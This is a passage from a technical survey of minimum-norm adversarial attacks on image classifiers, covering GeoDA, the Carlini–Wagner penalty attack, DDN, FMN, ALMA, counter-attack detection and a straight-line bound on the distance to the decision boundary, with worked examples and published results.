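With r/R = 2 on the side that bends away, a full move multiplies the error by −2, so the error doubles and changes sides. A half move multiplies it by −0.5, so it still changes sides but halves. This is why MarginAttack, whose moves shrink, needs a limit on curvature only where the boundary bends around the input. SuperDeepFool makes full moves. In its run on the ellipse, where r/R was 0.42, the point crossed to the other side of the nearest boundary point and ended up a little under half as far from it.

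It is uncertain whether trained networks satisfy κr < 1. GeoDA cites evidence that boundaries have low mean curvature near data, but the theorem needs a limit on curvature in every direction, and a low average over thousands of directions allows strong curvature in a few. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues measured a curvature ratio of 74 at CIFAR-10 inputs, which is an upper limit on how sharply the level set through a typical input bends. Multiplying it by their median distance of 0.09 gives 6.7. Because this is an upper limit and is above 1, κr could still be above or below 1 on ordinary networks.

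The limited number of queries adds a second source of error. The paper's bound on the error in the estimated normal is roughly √(d/N) for d input values and N queries. Two unit vectors are at most 2 apart, so for ImageNet images with 150,528 values the bound is uninformative until N exceeds about 37,600. The experiments used at most 20,000 queries in total.

GeoDA uses about 40% more queries in each round than in the one before, because a rough direction is good enough early on. Its median ℓ2 distance on an ImageNet ResNet-50 was 11.76 after 1,000 queries, 3.35 after 5,000 and 1.06 after 20,000.

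Rahmati, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Dai (2021), in *Adversarial Training May Be a Double-Edged Sword*, used DeepFool to measure a median distance to the boundary of 0.209 on an ordinary ResNet-50. Even after 20,000 queries, GeoDA's estimate was about five times as large, and DeepFool's estimate may itself be too large.

Adversarial training tends to flatten the boundary, which helps attacks that approximate it linearly. Rahmati and colleagues found that DeepFool needed a median of two iterations on an adversarially trained ResNet-50 and four on an ordinary one, although the median distance to the boundary was 17 times as large for the adversarially trained network. GeoDA and HopSkipJumpAttack found perturbations of similar length on the ordinary network, but GeoDA's were much shorter on the adversarially trained one.

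Under the label-only attacks, adversarial training increased the measured distance by a factor of less than 17, and the factor rose with the number of queries. Rahmati and colleagues conclude that adversarial training protects less well against an attacker who sees only labels. The distances these attacks estimate exceed DeepFool's by a larger factor on the ordinary network than on the adversarially trained one, so they understate the difference between the two networks.

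## Penalty methods and the Carlini–Wagner attack

A minimum-norm attack has to change the class and keep the perturbation short. SuperDeepFool and MarginAttack alternate between steps that serve each aim. A penalty method adds a term for each aim into one function and minimises it by gradient descent.

*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) introduced the best-known attack of this kind. Carlini and Wagner built it to test defensive distillation, a training method that had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%, and the new attack succeeded on every image.

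### The objective

For an input x and a candidate z, the ℓ2 version of the attack minimises

F(z) = ‖z − x‖² + a · max(f(z), 0).

Here f(z) is the logit margin of the original class at z, and a is a positive weight, often written c. The second term is the penalty, which is positive while the original class has the largest logit and zero once another class does.

Carlini and Wagner's own version is targeted, so its penalty is the amount by which the highest other logit exceeds the target's. To estimate the distance to the boundary, a researcher runs the attack against every other class and keeps the smallest perturbation. Carlini and Wagner describe a single untargeted run as taking less computation but often being less accurate.

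Szegedy and colleagues had used a penalty based on cross-entropy. Carlini and Wagner compared seven penalties and found a threefold difference in quality between the best and the worst. Penalties based on softmax outputs can be almost flat near the original image and steep near the boundary. For one of them, the average gradient was 2⁻²⁰ near the original image and 2⁻¹ at the closest adversarial example, about 500,000 times larger. A weight large enough to move the attack away from the original image is then far too large near the boundary. The logits change much more evenly, so one weight can work for the whole path.

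To keep the pixels valid, the attack writes each one as ½(tanh w + 1), which lies between 0 and 1 for any w, and optimises w instead.

### Where the minimum lies

The affine example from earlier sections, f = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 15 at the input (3, 4), shows what the weight does. The best direction is straight towards the boundary, and after a move of length s the margin is 10 − 5s. Until the boundary, the objective is therefore

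F = s² + a(10 − 5s).

Its derivative, 2s − 5a, is zero at s = 2.5a. Beyond the boundary at s = 2, only the s² term remains, and it increases with s.

| Weight a | Minimum of F | Length of the perturbation | Margin there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | (2.7, 3.6) | 0.5 | 7.5 |
| 0.4 | (2.4, 3.2) | 1 | 5 |
| 0.6 | (2.1, 2.8) | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.8 | (1.8, 2.4) | 2 | 0 |
| 8 | (1.8, 2.4) | 2 | 0 |

With a = 0.4, the minimum is halfway to the boundary, so the class hasn't changed. For any weight a ≥ 0.8, the minimum is exactly on the boundary. The threshold for an affine classifier is twice the boundary distance divided by the length of the gradient, which here is 2 × 2/5 = 0.8.

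The minimum stays on the boundary because F has a kink there. At a = 8, the slope of F is −36 just before the boundary and +4 just after it. A smooth penalty has no kink. If the margin is squared, the minimum is at s = 1.90 for a = 0.8 and s = 1.99 for a = 8, and it never reaches 2. The logistic penalty log(1 + eᶠ), which is the cross-entropy loss for two classes, remains positive after the class changes. With this penalty, the minimum is on the boundary only at a = 1.6, and at a = 3.2 it is beyond the boundary, at s = 2.19.

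The kinked penalty also gives the exact distance to a curved boundary if the global minimum of F is at a point where the penalty is zero. F equals the squared distance from x at that point, and no other point with zero penalty has a lower value, so the point must be a nearest boundary point. Any error in the distance then comes from an optimiser that stops somewhere other than the global minimum.

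### Searching for the weight

A large weight makes the minimum harder to find, even though every weight above the threshold gives the same minimum in the affine example. With a fixed step size of 0.01, gradient descent in the example jumps forward by about 0.36 near the boundary if a = 8, and by about 0.01 if a = 1. After crossing, it moves back by about 0.04 per step in both cases, until the class reverts and it jumps forward again.

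A large weight can also create more places for the attack to stop. For the ellipse x²/4 + y² = 1 with the input at its centre, the nearest boundary points are (0, ±1) and the farthest are (±2, 0). The same calculation gives a threshold of 1 for the near points and 4 for the far ones. When a is between 1 and 4, a far point is not a stationary point of F, because moving back towards the centre lowers F, but it becomes one when a exceeds 4. However, a small weight does not always favour nearer points. The threshold also depends on the gradient, so a distant boundary where the margin falls steeply can have a low threshold.

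On MNIST, Carlini and Wagner found that the attack rarely succeeded with a weight below 0.1. It always succeeded with a weight above 1, but the perturbations were longer. They recommend the smallest weight for which the attack succeeds. In 70% of cases, the resulting distance was within 5% of the best over all weights, and in 98% it was within 30%.

The right weight must be found separately for each input. Rony, Hafemann and colleagues ran the attack on MNIST in *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (2018) and found that the best weights ranged from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵, a 65,536-fold range. Adversarially trained models often needed larger weights. Based on the threshold formula, a likely reason is that these models tend to have larger boundary distances and smaller gradients. Multiplying all the logits by 10 would divide the threshold by 10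 without moving the boundary.

Carlini and Wagner searched for the weight in 20 rounds of binary search, each with 10,000 iterations of Adam, a form of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each coordinate. This takes 200,000 gradient computations for one input and one target. They also suggested starting from several random points, because gradient descent can end in a poor local minimum.

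Pixels in stored images can take only 256 values, so perturbations have to be rounded. A perturbation of ℓ2 length 0.1, spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, changes each by 0.0018. That is less than half the gap between neighbouring pixel levels, so rounding would undo it completely. Real perturbations are less even, but when rounding made an attack fail, Carlini and Wagner had to adjust pixels one at a time until it worked again. The distance to the nearest valid image file of another class can therefore be larger than the distance to the boundary.

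### A proof of convergence to the boundary

Rottmann and colleagues proved their convergence result for the ℓ2 attack on ReLU networks. On such a network, F is a smooth quadratic within each affine region, with kinks at the borders between regions and at the decision boundary. At a kink, the proof uses a generalised gradient, which can be any weighted average of the gradients on the adjoining pieces. Each iteration has three steps:

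1. Choose a generalised gradient Gₖ of F at the current point zₖ.
2. Move to zₖ − αₖGₖ, where αₖ is the step size.
3. Clip any pixel that has left the range from 0 to 1.

The step sizes must shrink to zero and add up to infinity, while their squares add up to a finite number. The sequence 1, 1/2, 1/3, … meets all three conditions. The infinite sum means that the attack can move as far as necessary to reach its destination, and the shrinking steps end the jumping back and forth across the boundary.

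A 1998 theorem by Solodov and Zavriev then shows that the iterates converge to a stationary point of F, where some generalised gradient is zero. The theorem requires each stationary point to be isolated, meaning that some neighbourhood of it contains no others. Otherwise the iterates could drift forever along a continuous set of stationary points. *Stochastic subgradient method converges on tame functions* (Davis, Drusvyatskiy and Kakade, 2018) independently supports part of this result by proving that, for a wide class of functions that includes ReLU networks, every point the iterates keep returning to is stationary.

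Rottmann and colleagues prove isolation for large weights, assuming that the gradients on the adjoining regions are linearly independent. A shorter argument needs neither condition:

- Divide the inside of the pixel range into finitely many flat pieces (regions, faces, edges and so on), so that the same affine formulas for the penalty meet at every point of a piece.
- Suppose z and z′ are stationary points on the same piece. Then 2(x − z) and 2(x − z′) are both a times a weighted average of the same gradients, so z′ − z is a combination of differences between those gradients.
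- The formulas agree everywhere on the piece, so the differences between their gradients are perpendicular to it. But z′ − z lies along the piece, so it must be zero.

Each piece therefore contains at most one stationary point. Since there are finitely many pieces, all the stationary points are isolated.

The lemma about the boundary follows from the gradient of F. Beyond the boundary, the penalty is zero and the gradient is 2(z − x), which is zero only at the original input x. A small move towards x therefore always reduces F, so no point beyond the boundary is stationary. If the attack succeeds, its limit is not in the original class's region either, so it must be on the boundary.

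Where the boundary is smooth, such a limit is also a stationary boundary point, so the lemma gives stationary convergence, not just boundary convergence.

Rottmann and colleagues count a tie as a change of class, so an attack can succeed in the limit even if every iterate keeps the original class. This happens in the affine example at a = 0.8, where gradient descent with small steps approaches (1.8, 2.4) but never crosses the line.

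### Gaps between the theorem and practice

The lemma assumes that the attack succeeds. It can fail, for example, in the flat region of the two-unit network from earlier sections, where the gradient of F is zero at the input, so no penalty weight can make the attack move.

Rottmann and colleagues consider a weight of 2√n/c large enough, where n is the number of input values and c is the smallest gradient length in any region that touches the boundary. This is the threshold formula with the boundary distance replaced by √n, the longest possible distance within the pixel range. This choice avoids weights too small to hold the attack at the boundary, but there can still be flat regions farther away or kinks where opposing gradients cancel.

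The limit need not be the nearest boundary point. Rottmann and colleagues leave for future work the conditions under which it is even a local minimum of the distance, as well as the extension to norms other than ℓ2. The theorem also covers only limits where every pixel is strictly inside the allowed range. Most MNIST pixels start at 0, and the theorem would not cover a limit where some of them are still at 0.

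Practical attacks depart from the theorem's algorithm in other ways. CleverHans, the library that Rottmann and colleagues adapted, uses Adam and the tanh substitution, according to *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016). Inside the pixel range, the substitution leaves the stationary points unchanged because it multiplies each coordinate of the gradient by a positive number. Adam is a different algorithm, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. Every real run also stops after finitely many iterations, and the theorem gives no convergence rate.

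### Testing the end point with a second attack

If the attack ends next to the boundary, a second attack starting there should need only a tiny perturbation to change the class again. Other researchers had already used such "counter attacks" to detect attacked images, and Rottmann and colleagues explain why this works.

Suppose the first attack stops within ε of its limit z\*. A second attack then provably stays within 3ε of z\* until it crosses the boundary, so its perturbation is at most 4ε long. This result requires a small enough initial step, a large enough weight, non-zero gradients and a neighbourhood of z\* containing only regions that touch z\*. As the first attack runs longer, ε shrinks to zero, while an unattacked image stays at a fixed positive distance from the boundary. In the limit, the length of the second perturbation therefore separates attacked from unattacked images perfectly.

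Rottmann and colleagues first tested this on two-dimensional points, where they could check the assumptions. They trained a ReLU network with 8 hidden units to separate two interlocking crescents, then ran each attack for up to 2,048 iterations. They located the limits by evaluating the network on a fine grid. Whenever the first attack ended within ε of its limit, the second stayed within 3ε. With enough iterations, detection was perfect, although the first attack had not fully converged after 2,048 iterations.

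They then ran both attacks on images for 1,000 iterations with default settings. The AUROC in the table is the probability that a randomly chosen unattacked image needs a longer perturbation than a randomly chosen attacked one, so 50% is chance level. The return rate is the share of attacked images that the second attack returned to their original class.

| ℓ2 attacks | AUROC | Return rate | Images returned |
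|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.13% | 99.94% | 4,997 of 5,000 |
| ImageNet | 96.04% | 97.20% | 486 of 500 |

A short second perturbation is strong evidence that the first attack ended near the boundary. If a perturbation of length 0.01 changes the class at the end point, the boundary is at most 0.01 away, whether or not the theorem's assumptions hold. The AUROC is less direct evidence because it compares two groups of lengths without giving the lengths themselves.

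The test cannot show that the first attack found a nearby part of the boundary. A binary search between the input and a random image of another class would also end next to the boundary, and a second attack from there would be just as short. The results therefore support boundary convergence but not the stronger claim in the lemma.

The return rate gives some information about which boundary the first attack reached. Any change of class is a return when there are only two classes, but with ten or a thousand, a return means that the original class lies across the boundary that the second attack crossed. When the first attack on CIFAR-10 was targeted, the return rate fell to 73.32%. A likely reason is that the targeted penalty vanishes when the target class ties with the highest-scoring other class, which may be a third class rather than the original one.

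Carlini and Wagner's full penalty includes a required confidence margin κ, which would weaken the test. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) points out that with κ = 0, a slight further change may undo the misclassification, which the second attack exploits.

In the affine example, with a large enough weight, κ = 5 moves the end point to (1.2, 1.6), 1 beyond the boundary, and κ = 10 moves it to (0.6, 0.8), 2 beyond. At κ = 10, the second attack needs a perturbation of length 2, the same as for the unattacked input, so the test can no longer distinguish the attacked input from the unattacked one. However, the first perturbation has doubled in length from 2 to 4. Rottmann and colleagues did not test such margins, but they expected that some trace of the attack would remain detectable.

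### Adapting a radius: DDN and FMN

The search for the weight takes up most of the cost of the Carlini–Wagner attack. Decoupled direction and norm (DDN), the attack that Rony and colleagues proposed, has no weight. It keeps a radius ε and updates it after every gradient step:

1. If the current point still has the original class, multiply ε by 1 + γ. If the class has changed, multiply it by 1 − γ.
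2. Take a step of fixed length along the gradient of the cross-entropy loss.
3. Rescale the total perturbation to length ε, and clip the pixels.

The attack returns the shortest perturbation that changed the class. The gradient determines only the direction, so it doesn't matter that cross-entropy is nearly flat near most inputs. Attacking 1,000 ImageNet images took less than 10 minutes, compared with over 35 hours for Carlini–Wagner.

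The iterates cannot settle on the boundary, because the radius changes at every step. In the affine example, every gradient step points straight at the boundary, so only the radius matters. Starting from a radius of 1 with γ = 0.05, the radius grows to 2.079 after 15 steps and the class changes. It then alternates between values just below and just above 2:

2.079, 1.975, 2.074, 1.970, 2.069, …

Each pair of steps multiplies the radius by (1 + γ)(1 − γ) = 1 − γ², or 0.9975, so the successful radii slowly decrease. After 30 more steps, the radius is 2.002, which is 0.1% above the boundary distance. The oscillation therefore acts as a slow search for the boundary along a fixed direction. On a curved boundary, the direction also turns until the gradient is parallel to the perturbation, which is the condition for a stationary boundary point.

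Pintor and colleagues extended the idea to other norms in the fast minimum-norm attack (FMN). FMN differs from DDN in four main ways:

- It shortens a perturbation that exceeds the radius but leaves a shorter one alone. DDN's constant rescaling interferes with the search in norms that favour changing few pixels.
- It follows the gradient of the logit margin instead of cross-entropy.
- Until the class first changes, it sets the radius to the current length plus a linear estimate of the remaining distance, like DeepFool's. In the affine example, the first radius is 2, which is exactly right.
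- It reduces γ over the run, following a cosine curve. If γ falls from 0.05 to 0.001, the jumps around a radius of 2 shrink from 0.1 to 0.002.

*HO-FMN* (2024), which tunes FMN's settings automatically, describes a version that starts with no limit on the radius, so that the attack can search freely before the radius constrains it.

DDN and FMN in effect run a fixed-budget attack while changing the budget. They grow or shrink the sphere whose radius is the budget until it just touches the decision boundary, so that an optimum on the sphere is also a boundary point. Deng, He and colleagues (2020) prove in *Towards Understanding the Dynamics of the First-Order Adversaries* that a fixed-budget attack with small steps ends close to a local optimum on this sphere. Their result holds with high probability for wide two-layer networks with random weights, provided the budget is small. It doesn't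 cover trained networks or a changing radius, and Pintor and colleagues rely on experiments to show that FMN converges.

### Adapting the weight during the run

Another way to avoid the search is to keep the penalty but adjust its weight as the attack proceeds. *PDPGD* (Matyasko and Chau, 2021) treats this as a game between two players. One player changes the perturbation to reduce the sum of its length and the weighted penalty, and the other changes the weight to increase that sum. While the original class has the highest score, a larger weight increases the sum, so the weight rises. Both players move at every iteration, so the attack never has to restart with a new weight.

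The affine example shows why this leads to oscillation. Take the total s² + a(10 − 5s), without cutting the penalty off at zero, and let s and a both start at 0 and change continuously:

- s changes at the rate 5a − 2s,
- a changes at the rate 10 − 5s.

Both rates are zero only when s equals the boundary distance, 2, and a equals the threshold weight, 0.8. But the weight keeps rising until the perturbation reaches the boundary, and by then it is above 0.8 and pushes the perturbation too far. The length s rises to 3.05, falls to 1.45, then rises to 2.29, with each swing away from 2 about half the size of the one before. A weight that responds only to the current margin always lags in this way.

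*Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* (Rony, Granger and colleagues, 2020) uses a standard method from constrained optimisation that replaces the kinked penalty with a smooth function P of the margin. Each update sets the weight to the slope of P at the current margin. Suppose the weight starts at 1, and so does a second parameter that controls how strongly P curves. With the paper's choice of P, the weight rises to 2.13 if the original class leads by 0.5 and falls to 0.44 if another class leads by 0.5. The weight stays the same only at a tie, so the method can settle only on the boundary.

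The standard method minimises the objective almost completely before each change of weight. This is too slow for an attack, so the group's attack, ALMA, changes the weight at every iteration. The weight then tends to spike, and each spike pushes the perturbation well beyond the boundary. ALMA smooths the spikes with a moving average that keeps 90% of the old weight. On one MNIST digit, this reduced the final ℓ2 distance from 2.13 to 1.71. ALMA also divides the margin by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits, so rescaling the logits has no effect.

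ALMA never projects onto a ball, so it works with any distance that has a usable gradient. The group also ran it with a measure of perceived colour difference and with one based on the internal features of an image network. DDN and FMN would need a projection designed for each.

FMN and ALMA, like DDN, return the shortest perturbation that changed the class, not the last one. The oscillation can therefore make the measured distance slightly too large, by about the size of the last few swings, unless a line search removes the excess.

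Adaptive methods have largely replaced the search for a fixed weight. Scionis and colleagues built their ensembles from seven minimum-norm attacks, including DDN, FMN, ALMA, and the method of Matyasko and Chau, but not Carlini–Wagner. They also converted APGD, a fixed-budget attack that adjusts its step size, into a minimum-norm attack by giving it an adaptive radius like FMN's.

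## An error bound for inputs close to the boundary

The convergence theorems for DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack show that the end point is on the boundary, but not how much farther it can be from the input than the nearest boundary point. Brau and colleagues prove a limit for a simpler procedure, which follows the gradient at the input in a straight line until it meets the boundary. For inputs close enough to the boundary, this line is at most ρ times as long as the shortest distance to the boundary, where ρ is between √2 and 2.

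### One gradient and one straight line

Suppose the sign of a single score f decides the class. Let d be the ℓ2 distance from an input x to the boundary, and let t be the distance from x to the first boundary point in the direction

−sgn(f(x)) ∇f(x) / ‖∇f(x)‖,

which is the direction in which the score approaches zero fastest at x. The line ends on the boundary, so t is never less than d. Finding t takes one gradient and then a search along a line for a zero of f.

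The ellipse from earlier sections, with f = x²/4 + y² − 1, shows how the error depends on the input:

| Input | Boundary distance d | Straight-line distance t | t/d |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1.8, 0.3) | 0.089 | 0.089 | 1.00 |
| (2, 1) | 0.558 | 0.571 | 1.02 |
| (1, 0) | 0.816 | 1 | 1.22 |
| (0.1, 0) | 0.998 | 1.9 | 1.90 |

At the centre of the ellipse, the gradient is zero, so it gives no line to follow. The gradient line from (10, 1) misses the ellipse. A useful bound on t must therefore exclude inputs far from the boundary.

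### Tubular neighbourhoods

The tubular neighbourhood of radius σ is the set of inputs whose distance to the boundary is less than σ. If the boundary is a smooth closed surface and σ is small enough, every input in this set has exactly one nearest boundary point.

For the ellipse, that radius is 0.5, the radius of curvature at its sharpest points, (±2, 0). The input (1, 0) is more than 0.5 from the boundary and has two nearest boundary points, (1.33, 0.75) and (1.33, −0.75). The gradient there points between them, so the straight line along it meets the boundary at (2, 0).

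Brau and colleagues make three assumptions to obtain such a neighbourhood:

- The score f has derivatives of every order.
- The gradient of f is not zero anywhere on the boundary.
- The score is positive outside some large ball, which keeps the boundary within a bounded region.

The last assumption excludes curves such as y = sin(x²), which oscillates faster as x grows. Its bends become arbitrarily tight, so no single radius works along its whole length. A single corner causes the same problem, because inputs on its inner side can have two nearest boundary points no matter how close they are to the corner.

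### Why the line must cross the boundary soon

Let p be the nearest boundary point to x, and let r be the distance between them. The proof rests on two facts about inputs close to the boundary:

- The gradient hardly turns between x and p. For any angle α, the gradients at the two points differ by less than α once x is close enough.
- The boundary is nearly flat around p. For any β between 0 and 1, the part of the boundary within r of p stays within βr of the tangent plane at p, once r is small enough.

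The boundary near p therefore lies in a thin slab around the tangent plane, and the line from x heads almost straight towards it. The proof then has three steps:

1. The input is r away from the tangent plane, so the line has to advance r + βr in the perpendicular direction to get through the slab. If it is at an angle θ to the perpendicular, this takes a length of (1 + β)r/cos θ.
2. The slab contains the boundary only within the ball of radius r around p. The input is on the surface of this ball, and the line leaves it again after a length of 2r cos θ. The line gets through the slab inside the ball if 1 + β ≤ 2cos²α, which is the same as β ≤ cos 2α.
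3. On the far side of the slab, inside the ball, f has the opposite sign. The line must therefore have crossed the boundary already.

Brau and colleagues set β equal to cos 2α, the largest value that step 2 allows. The length in step 1 is then at most 2r cos α, which gives

d ≤ t ≤ ρd, with ρ = 2cos α.

Angles between 0 and 45° give values of ρ between √2 and 2.

Oddly, a smaller angle gives a worse bound. The reason is that a smaller α comes with a larger β, so a better-aimed line has to pass through a thicker slab. The proof doesn't need this link, because step 2 works for any β up to cos 2α, and in general

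t ≤ d(1 + β)/cos α.

With α = 10° and β = 0.05, the line is at most 7% too long. Both α and β can be as small as desired for inputs close enough to the boundary, so t/d approaches 1 there, as in the ellipse example. The lower limit of √2 on ρ comes from how the theorem ties β to α, not from the geometry.

### How wide the neighbourhood is

The theorem is useful only if its neighbourhood contains inputs of interest. Let m be the smallest gradient length in the neighbourhood, and let M be the largest size of the second derivatives, which limits how much the gradient can change per unit of distance. Brau and colleagues show that it is enough for the input to be within both

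½(1 − cos α) m/M and 2β m/M

of the boundary. The radius grows with the size of the gradient and shrinks as the second derivatives grow. For an affine score M is zero, so there is no limit on the radius. Multiplying the score by 10 multiplies m and M alike and leaves the radius unchanged.

A wide neighbourhood needs a large α for one expression and a large β for the other, but β = cos 2α falls as α rises. The two expressions are equal at α ≈ 43°, where ρ ≈ 1.461 and the radius is about 0.135 m/M. Brau and colleagues prefer this value of ρ because it gives the widest neighbourhood that their formulas guarantee.

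On the ellipse, M is 2 and m is slightly below 1, so the guaranteed radius is only about 0.065. The point (2, 1) is more than eight times that distance from the boundary, yet the straight line from it was only 2% too long.

The published derivation of these expressions contains a slip. It limits the ℓ1 length of x − p and then treats the limit as if it applied to the ℓ2 length, but a short ℓ2 length does not guarantee a short ℓ1 length. The expressions are correct all the same, and a direct argument in ℓ2 gives a better result. The gradient's direction turns by at most M/m radians per unit of distance, and within r of p the boundary departs from the tangent plane by at most r²M/(2m). Writing k = dM/m, the three steps of the proof then give

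t ≤ d(1 + k/2)/cos k, as long as k/2 ≤ cos 2k.

At the edge of the published neighbourhood, where k = 0.135, the line is at most 8% too long rather than 46%. A factor of 1.461 holds up to k ≈ 0.53, so the neighbourhood can be almost four times as wide.

Even the wider neighbourhood is probably too narrow to include typical inputs to ordinary networks. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues measured an average curvature ratio of 74 on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network. If M/m equals 74, the radius is 0.0018 by the published formula and 0.007 by the sharper one, both far below their median distance to the boundary of 0.09. If M/m equals 1.7, the ratio for their adversarially trained network, the radii are 0.08 and 0.31. These radii are rough because M/m depends on the worst values in the whole neighbourhood and may be much larger than the average ratio at the inputs.

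The constants m and M can't be read off a trained network, but M can be bounded. In *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks*, Singla and Feizi (2020) derive a computable upper bound on the second derivatives of networks with differentiable activation functions. They use it to prove a lower bound on the boundary distance directly, by convex optimisation. They also add the upper bound to the training loss to favour networks that are easier to certify. On MNIST, this gave a certified robust accuracy of 69.79% with two layers and 53.19% with four, compared with about 45% for another training method at both depths.

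*Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) calls the exact distance effectively intractable for networks with differentiable activations, and also uses lower bounds. The theorem by Brau and colleagues requires both a bound on M and a value for m, which in turn requires a proof that the gradient does not become too small anywhere in the neighbourhood.

### Several classes

With more than two classes, Brau and colleagues offer two ways to choose the line. For each other class k, the closest-boundary version follows the gradient of f_c − f_k until c and k tie, then keeps the shortest of these lines. The fast-outer-boundary version follows the gradient of the logit margin, which initially points towards the tie with the runner-up, and stops at the first change of class. It needs only one search, regardless of the number of classes.

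The theorem also holds for the closest-boundary version. At the nearest boundary point, some rival class ties with c. If the input is within the radius for that pair of classes, the line for that rival is at most ρ times the distance to that point. The shortest line over all rivals is no longer than this one, so the same bound applies to it.

Brau and colleagues make the same claim for the fast-outer-boundary version, but the logit margin has kinks where the runner-up changes, so it doesn't meet the smoothness assumption. An affine example with three classes shows that the claim can fail. Let

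- f_c − f₂ = x₁,
- f_c − f₃ = 10x₂.

At (2, 0.5) the line leads to the boundary with the runner-up, class 2, and is four times as long as the distance to the boundary with class 3. The ratio is still 4 at (0.002, 0.0005) and at inputs even closer to the corner. The fast-outer-boundary version therefore has no neighbourhood in which ρ is at most 2, while the closest-boundary version gives the exact distance at every input.

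### Distances on four datasets

Brau and colleagues tested both versions on four networks: small LeNets for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (greyscale pictures of clothing in ten classes), a 32-layer residual network for CIFAR-10, and a compact network for GTSRB, the German traffic-sign dataset, with 43 classes. They searched along each line by bisection, but first halved the search interval repeatedly and kept the shortest one whose far end had a different class. This makes the search more likely to find the first boundary crossing.

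They compared the results with DeepFool, DDN and an "iterative penalty" attack similar to Carlini–Wagner. The penalty attack ran Adam for up to 10,000 steps at each penalty weight and adjusted the weight in 12 bisection steps. It occasionally found a longer perturbation than DeepFool or DDN, so they used the shortest of the three results for each image as the reference distance. They call this distance the "ground truth", although it isn't proven to be the minimum.

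| Method | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | Model evaluations on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast outer boundary | 1.645 | 0.455 | 0.508 | 2.221 | 17 |
| Closest boundary | 1.467 | 0.385 | 0.483 | 1.667 | 17 per class |
| DeepFool | 1.526 | 0.318 | 0.346 | 1.516 | 3 per class |
| DDN | 1.287 | 0.281 | 0.338 | 1.343 | 1,000 |
| Iterative penalty | 1.198 | 0.261 | 0.289 | 1.262 | 50,609 |
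| Reference (shortest of the three attacks) | 1.172 | 0.255 | 0.283 | 1.204 | – |

The averages cover only correctly classified images on which the algorithms converged and whose reference distance was below 2 (MNIST and GTSRB) or 0.5 (Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10). The closest-boundary version uses 17 evaluations per class, of which one needs a gradient and the other 16 only compute the scores.

On CIFAR-10, the closest-boundary average is 71% above the reference, compared with 22% for DeepFool, 19% for DDN and 2% for the penalty attack. Since 71% is more than the 46% that ρ = 1.461 allows, the bound must fail for some of these images, which are presumably too far from the boundary. The group's breakdown by distance supports this explanation, since the straight line was accurate for images near the boundary and the iterated attacks were better for images farther away.

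On MNIST, the closest-boundary average was 25% above the reference, slightly better than DeepFool's 30%. A likely reason is that DeepFool can step well past the boundary, whereas bisection returns to it.

### Turning the estimate into a guarantee

If the radius σ for a given ρ is known, the theorem gives a certified lower bound for every input, including those outside the neighbourhood. An input inside the neighbourhood has a boundary distance of at least t/ρ, and an input outside it has a distance of at least σ. In either case,

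d ≥ min(σ, t/ρ).

Suppose σ is 0.13 and ρ is 1.461. If t = 0.146, the boundary lies between 0.10 and 0.146 from the input. If t = 0.4, the lower bound is 0.13. Pixel limits don't affect the lower bound, because they can only increase the distance to the boundary. However, the straight line may leave the permitted pixel range and end at an invalid image.

σ is unknown for real networks, so Brau and colleagues estimated it from data. They took a random 60% of the test images, found those for which t was more than ρ times the reference distance, and used the smallest reference distance among them as their estimate of the radius σ. The bound held for every image in the sample below that distance.

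They then checked the estimate in two ways. One was to run DDN, DeepFool, PGD and a one-step gradient attack on each image with a budget of t/ρ. If the lower bound is valid, all these attacks must fail on images within the estimated radius. All failed on MNIST and GTSRB, but a few succeeded on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. The paper is inconsistent about the number of images affected, giving one in each of these two datasets in the text but three and five in a figure caption.

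The other check compared both t/ρ and the CLEVER estimate with the reference distance. CLEVER estimates a lower bound from gradients sampled around the input. A "failure" in the table is a supposed lower bound that exceeds the reference distance.

| Dataset | Estimated radius for ρ = 1.461 | Images within the radius | Failures of t/ρ | Failures of CLEVER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.59 | 970 | 0.21% | 32.27% |
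| Fashion-MNIST | 0.08 | 715 | 0.14% | 42.66% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.13 | 852 | 0.12% | 48.94% |
| GTSRB | 0.58 | 745 | 0.54% | 66.58% |

The straight-line method clearly did better, but Brau and colleagues limited CLEVER to 20 model evaluations per class to match the compute their own method uses. CLEVER's recommended setting uses 512,000 gradient evaluations. The comparison therefore shows which method is better with very little compute, not how accurate CLEVER is in normal use.

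The percentages for t/ρ correspond to two, one, one and four images. These failures are rare, but each one shows that an estimated radius is too large. They also occurred on MNIST and GTSRB, where the attack test found none, because the reference distance includes results from the stronger penalty attack. The true number of failures may be higher, because a lower bound that exceeds the boundary distance goes undetected if it is still below the reference distance.

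Brau and colleagues describe their results as leading to "provable robustness guarantees". The theorem is proven, but the experiments don't show that its conditions hold. An estimated radius can only shrink as more images are tested, and they acknowledge having no result on how close the estimate is to the true radius.

The search along the line adds another uncertainty. Even with the preliminary halving, bisection can skip two crossings that lie close together and then return a length greater than t. The group also tried Newton's method, which is more prone to this error. It needed only three or four evaluations and gave almost the same average distances, but the estimated radius for the closest-boundary version on CIFAR-10 fell from 0.13 to 0.00.

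The smoothness assumption is the most serious problem, because ReLU units and max-pooling create kinks. Suppose we change the two-unit network from earlier sections slightly, so that f₁ = 1 and f₂ = max(0, x₁) + 3max(0, x₂). At (0.99, −0.0001) the gradient points along the first axis, and a line in that direction meets the boundary after 0.01. The nearest boundary point is only 0.0033 away, on the piece where x₁ + 3x₂ = 1, so the distance along the line is about three times the true distance. This ratio stays the same as the input moves straight toward the corner at (1, 0), so no radius works for this network for any ρ up to 2.

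Brau and colleagues concede that their assumptions don't hold in general, but argue that in practice one can treat f as a rounded version of a smooth function. Such a smooth function exists, but its second derivatives may be very large. If the slope changes by 1 over a width of 0.001, M is at least 1,000. With gradients of length about 1, the guaranteed radius is then at most 0.00014.

### Networks whose score is the distance

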